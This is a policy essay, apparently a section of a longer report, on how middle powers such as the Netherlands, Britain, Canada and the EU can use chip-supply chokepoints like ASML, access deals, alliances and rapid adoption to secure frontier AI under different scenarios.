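A *chokepoint* is a step in the AI supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly replace. The best-known one is in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the only machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC needs these machines to make the Nvidia chips that American developers need.

EUV is very hard to copy. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, quotes a New Yorker account of how it works. Lasers hit droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second and turn them into plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss then gather the light, and a speck of tin a nanometre wide would spoil them. Getting this to work even once took decades of research.

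A government with legal power over such exports can threaten to stop them, and might be promised access to frontier models in return for letting them continue. But a government does not necessarily control an important company based in its country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies with headquarters in Switzerland, but only one for production on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor local production is enough to give a government control. The Netherlands is unusually well placed because it has both ASML's headquarters and its main factory.

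### Can the Dutch use ASML without American consent?

The Dutch government can refuse to let ASML export a machine without asking Washington. It can't let ASML sell wherever it likes.

EU law requires a licence to export EUV machines, and the Dutch government decides on ASML's applications. A general EU authorisation covers most of these exports to the United States, but not to Taiwan or South Korea, where most of the machines go. The Dutch could therefore, without passing a new law, hurt American AI companies by delaying licences for exports to TSMC. The EU could also restrict exports under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, and the Netherlands could not veto that alone. But the June order on Anthropic's models came with no demand on Europe, so it probably would not have counted as coercion.

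The United States has some control over where the Dutch company ASML can sell its machines. American export rules cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings notes, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its EUV machines. So far the Dutch have used their chokepoint mostly for American purposes. They have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 at Washington's urging, and later added licence requirements for some older machines.

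The San Diego factory also makes a Dutch refusal risky. If the Dutch held back machines from TSMC, Washington could hold back light sources, and ASML would have no complete EUV machine to sell to anyone.

A refusal would also work slowly, because the machines that chipmakers already own would keep running. If chipmakers had 250 EUV machines and planned to add 50 a year, a one-year halt would leave them with 17% fewer machines than planned, and a two-year halt 29% fewer. At roughly €200 million per machine, ASML would lose about €10 billion in sales a year from the start. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would hurt chipmakers sooner, but it would also cut the supply of chips to Europe.

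Leicht wrote in *The Awareness Gap* that controls on ASML's exports might go against Dutch and European economic interests but could still appeal to a desperate government. Brookings firmly opposes treating such supply positions as "instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It proposes making mutual dependence more visible instead, so that both sides have a reason for restraint.

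A chokepoint is therefore most useful as a deterrent against something severe, such as a long ban on selling chips or models to Europe. It is a poor way to influence how developers build AI. For example, the Dutch could not credibly threaten to stop ASML's exports over a thin safety report from OpenAI to the AI Office.

### Trading sites, energy and data for access

An access agreement is less confrontational. Leicht recommended in *Import Imperatives* that governments negotiate long-term framework agreements with frontier developers instead of leaving each company and ministry to buy its own subscription. The agreements would cover three risks.

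| Risk | What happens | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Prices rise, or the country gets a weaker model | Contracts and software that let users switch suppliers |
| Rationing | The supplier gives scarce compute to customers at home or to its own training runs | Capacity from several companies and countries, with some at home |
| Cut-off | Access stops altogether | Secure domestic systems for national security, and a shared fallback such as Mistral |

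The protections get more expensive further down the table, and Leicht warns governments not to buy a complete domestic system when their real worry is prices. He also accepts that no contract can remove the third risk.

In return, a country could offer sites for data centres. Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that allies should build data centres quickly and let American companies use them. The companies would promise to sell in the host country any model they sell in the United States. He preferred deals with companies to treaties with Washington because unrelated disputes can derail a treaty. He also argued that a company with billions invested abroad has a reason to lobby for its hosts.

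The June order shows the limits of such a promise. The loss of Fable would not have broken it, since Americans lost access too. The loss of Mythos would have broken it from 26 June, when only American organisations regained access, but Anthropic could not have kept the promise without disobeying its government. The lobbying might have helped, but an American company would not lose its investment in a French data centre by locking out French users, because the data centre could still serve customers in Chicago. France would have to make the company's power supply or permission to expand depend on continued access.

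The host government's bargaining position improves once a data centre is built, because the company can no longer take the project elsewhere. The chips inside need replacing every few years, and if the company also needs more power by then, the government can bargain again.

### How Leicht's advice changed

Leicht first argued for chokepoints in a broad sense in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, which advised these countries to buy enough compute to run AI for essential purposes and not to race to build models. They should specialise in whatever would still be scarce when intelligence became cheap, including lithography, industrial data, robots and factories. If AI multiplies what an economy can already do, an ally with good factories gives the United States more to multiply, which should give Washington a reason to share its models.

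*Import Imperatives*, from early 2026, kept this argument and added the contracts. It called building frontier AI at all costs a waste of time and resources. In March, Leicht asked on his blog *Threading the Needle* whether American allies could poach a frontier laboratory. By May, he was predicting in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

The US government's order on Anthropic's models followed a month later. Within days, Leicht published *The Moonshot*, which proposes a $500 billion joint developer. His case for it holds only if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and allies can't rely on the United States to share them. If either condition is false, cheaper hedges will do. He still described mutual dependence with the United States as the best hope, though not one that would work in every scenario. The same month, he told 80,000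 Hours that the joint project probably would not happen.

By October Leicht was promoting integration again. In "Alliance Engine", an essay that Caffarra quotes and attacks, he argues that European manufacturers should combine their data and expertise with American models. He has added a joint model as the plan for the worst case and is still looking for ways to avoid needing it, so he has not really switched from importing AI to building it.

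### Caffarra's objection

Caffarra (2026), of the EuroStack movement, argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this kind of integration would make Europe more dependent, moving its dependence from the cloud into the factory. In a second essay in November, she wrote that a model embedded in a manufacturer would take in information including the company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins. The model would run on an American company's computers, and she sees no reason to trust that the information would stay local.

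Caffarra's economic argument is that the supplier can raise its price once the manufacturer has signed and switching has become expensive. Suppose an American model is worth €30 million a year to a machine builder and a free open-weight model is worth €24 million. The American supplier can charge at most €6 million a year. The machine builder then connects the model to every production line, after which changing supplier would cost €40 million, or €8 million a year over five years. The supplier can now raise its price to almost €14 million a year. A contract might prevent this for a while, but Caffarra doubts that any contract survives as the technology and the business change.

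According to Caffarra, Leicht answers that the Americans are dependent too. They can't build all the data centres they need at home, and they want a share of the industrial profits, so neither side could risk cheating the other. Caffarra replies that Europeans heard the same argument about digital platforms. An app store needs apps, but there are two app stores and 2 million apps, so app developers had little say over the terms.

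That comparison works well for an ordinary manufacturer, which is one of thousands dealing with three or four leading laboratories. It works less well for ASML or Zeiss, because they and an American laboratory would find each other equally hard to replace.

A better answer, from Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, is for buyers to own the software that connects a model to their systems. If this cut the machine builder's switching cost from €40 million to €5 million, the supplier could charge only about €7 million a year. To protect the data as well, Brookings suggests *federated training*, in which each factory improves a shared model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model. The raw data stays in the plant, though some of the know-how may still leave with the changes.

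Leicht could also object that Caffarra's manufacturer may have no good substitute for American models. Caffarra points out that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have come much closer to the American ones. Leicht thinks they are usually a generation behind and warns that their developers may stop releasing them. A German company with fair terms and a weaker model could still lose customers to a Korean rival with the best one. European clouds would also run mostly on American chips for years, so avoiding American models would leave much of the dependence in place.

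Who is right depends on the frontier premium. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business work at a fraction of the price. If so, the machine builder would be giving deep access to its secrets for a small improvement, and Caffarra is right. If the premium is larger, the machine builder would lose more by refusing, but the supplier could also charge more. Either way, the machine builder should have a working alternative before it signs, because it will have less leverage if it starts looking afterwards.

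Caffarra also opposes offering sites and energy, and asks why American companies should build infrastructure that Europe considers essential. But her argument about lock-in is weaker for data centres, because the American company invests its own money in them, whereas the European manufacturer pays for industrial integration. A government that wants to bargain with Washington should therefore be more willing to trade sites than factory data.

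### Using AI faster than others

Some writers think governments should worry less about who owns the models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes a similar case for the UK and Canada, arguing that near-frontier models are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping.

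Rapid adoption of AI could give a country a little influence. Developers have more reason to keep serving a country whose companies spend heavily on AI, and officials who use it every day will know what to ask for in a contract. But this influence comes mostly from the same market power that regulation relies on, and a small country still has little of it.

Adoption also makes a cut-off more damaging. Losing frontier AI is a minor problem if it raises a country's output by 1%, but if it raises output by 10% and companies have reorganised around it, the government may have to accept almost any terms to get it back. ORF Middle East recommends building systems from the start that can work with several models, and planning how to leave each supplier. With those precautions, rapid adoption is probably the best way to keep some of the income from AI at home, but it won't change how OpenAI tests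 a model.

### Pooling among allies

Brookings proposes *modular sovereignty*. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, compute, testing and energy, while each country would control how it uses the results. They would focus on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar services, where buyers care who operates the system. They would have little hope of competing with China on price in ordinary factories, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

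The members would also make binding promises to buy from each other. A Korean company that knew European hospitals would buy its system could borrow against those sales. The members could buy chips together and keep a stockpile, which would give them time to respond if Washington restricted chip sales.

Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likely European and national funds amount to tens of billions. It suggests joint European borrowing, but every member state must agree to changes in the EU's long-term budget and sources of revenue.

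Washington would probably object to a club of middle powers. Brookings expects the United States to consider conditions on chip licences, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. The United States also has its own initiative to secure AI supply chains, Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling allies that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The draft was apparently a response to a new Chinese organisation, and Washington may never have sent it, but its wording is broad enough to cover a club of middle powers.

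A coalition could also lose members one at a time. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht imagines Washington offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. He wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a way they can't easily reverse. They would own shares in the resulting company, as European governments did with Airbus, and lose their investment if they left early.

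Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies for gaining more control over AI. One is to specialise in part of the supply chain until others can't do without it, and another is to align with one of the AI superpowers. These two can conflict. The Netherlands has specialised successfully, but its alliance with the United States limits what it can do with ASML.

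In October 2026 Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* argued that Britain should help advance cooperation among middle powers. Britain would contribute the AI Security Institute (AISI), which most potential partners would like to share. But the institute had just regained access to American models through private talks with Washington, so British ministers have good reason to put that relationship first.

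Canada and the EU have gone further towards a formal partnership. Before their Montréal summit in October, a group of Canadian foreign policy experts urged them to adopt a Middle Power Charter, analogous to Roosevelt and Churchill's 1941 Atlantic Charter. Under it, the two would unite to defend their independence and work together on essential technologies. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wanted technological sovereignty and AI governance at its centre. The leaders launched their Alliance for the Future six days after the Toronto Star published Tapscott's article.

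A charter of specific commitments would be more useful than a declaration of principles, which would not have helped anyone in June. Each member would agree to share compute with any other member that lost access, let its testers work with the other members' testers, and refuse any private deal that excluded the rest. The last promise would be the hardest to keep, particularly for Canada, which depends heavily on the American market.

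### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of all these positions depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy sort the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

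In *Chokepoint World*, one company or a small group pulls ahead. The leaders stop others from distilling their models and keep their methods secret, while American export controls limit China's supply of chips. Washington restricts the best models for security reasons, and governments compete for exceptions. Regulation would be worth little, because it can't make anyone offer a model. A domestic follower's models would be too weak to replace the restricted ones, so only a domestic developer at the frontier would help. Holding a chokepoint would be worth more than in any other scenario, because it gives the United States a reason not to cut a country off.

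In *Tiered Access*, the best models would also be much better than the alternatives, but they would improve slowly. A developer could sell the same model for years and would want foreign customers to help pay for it, so European rules would have some force. Domestic models would have their best chance here, because a joint project that took five years might still finish in time to matter. Chokepoints would help countries bargain for a higher tier, but slow progress would give the United States and China time to develop replacements for those chokepoints.

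*Transform or Die* combines fast progress with cheap copies. Everyone would get powerful AI within months, and countries that reorganised their companies and public services quickly would do best. Regulators would struggle to control models that anyone could download, so they would have to concentrate on how people used them. Countries would not need to train a domestic model from scratch, because adapting an open one would cost so little. Those that control chipmaking equipment would still earn a great deal from it, because everyone would need chips to run the models, but they would have less need to trade it for access to AI.

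AI would be closest to an ordinary product in *Adopt for Advantage*. Regulation would work much as Bradford described. Domestic developers could support themselves by selling to customers who wanted a local supplier. Chokepoints would be profitable for the companies that owned them, but governments would gain little by threatening to use them.

The next table is the writer's own application of the matrix to three of the cases, not Carnegie's.

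| Scenario | EU | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Use ASML and its German suppliers to deter a cut-off | Offer AISI's skills for access, and join a coalition if that fails | Offer energy and minerals, preferably through a coalition |
| Tiered Access | Bargain with the market and suppliers, and consider a joint developer | Use AISI to claim early access | Trade sites and power for access, and join a joint developer |
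| Transform or Die | Get open models into factories quickly | Get them into health, finance and public services | Pay companies such as Cohere to adapt them |
| Adopt for Advantage | Rely on the AI Act | Copy rules that developers already follow | Copy the same rules, with Cohere as an ordinary supplier |

The EU has something to bargain with in every scenario. Britain's best asset is its testing institute, which is most useful when access is scarce. Britain has fewer strong positions in the supply chain than the EU, and the most obvious one, the chip designer Arm, is based in Cambridge but belongs mostly to the Japanese company SoftBank. Canada depends most on its allies.

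Carnegie expects that the world may move between scenarios, but different tasks can also be in different scenarios at once. In late 2026 the premium is probably small for most office work and large for finding software flaws. A Dutch insurer could reasonably plan for Transform or Die while the country's cyber defence agency plans for Chokepoint World.

### Do chokepoints keep their value?

Carnegie claims that finding leverage at chokepoints is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers. The claim is right about income, since ASML will sell machines in all four scenarios, but too optimistic about bargaining power, because the other side can retaliate or find a substitute.

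China has shown that a chokepoint can force a superpower to bargain. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, and the United States reduced some tariffs and suspended a new export rule as part of a truce. But China could withstand American retaliation far better than the Netherlands could.

The Netherlands faced retaliation that same autumn. In September 2025 its government issued an order giving it control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. But Nexperia finished most of its chips at a factory in China, which the Dutch government could not control, and Beijing blocked their export. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order.

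Suppliers can lose leverage when their customers find substitutes. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and screens. South Korean production continued. Companies found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals at home, and Japanese exporters lost sales. ASML's machines are much harder to replace, but others are trying. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by 2025, though it had not yet made working chips, and the US government has backed a start-up that is developing a new light source.

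Farrell adds that everyone becomes less secure when every country tries to use its chokepoints. If the Dutch threatened to withhold machines, South Korea might wonder whether it was next and pay for an alternative, which would weaken later Dutch threats even if the first one succeeded.

These cases support Carnegie's advice to acquire chokepoints more than they support using them. A middle power that others need has some protection even if it never makes a threat, and it earns money in the meantime. Few countries can create such a position quickly. ASML, for example, began in 1984 and sold its first EUV machines for mass production only in the 2010s. But a government can protect the chokepoints it already has. Leicht recommends strict screening of foreign takeovers of chip suppliers and advanced manufacturers, because buyers may understand what these companies will be worth before the companies'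 own governments do.
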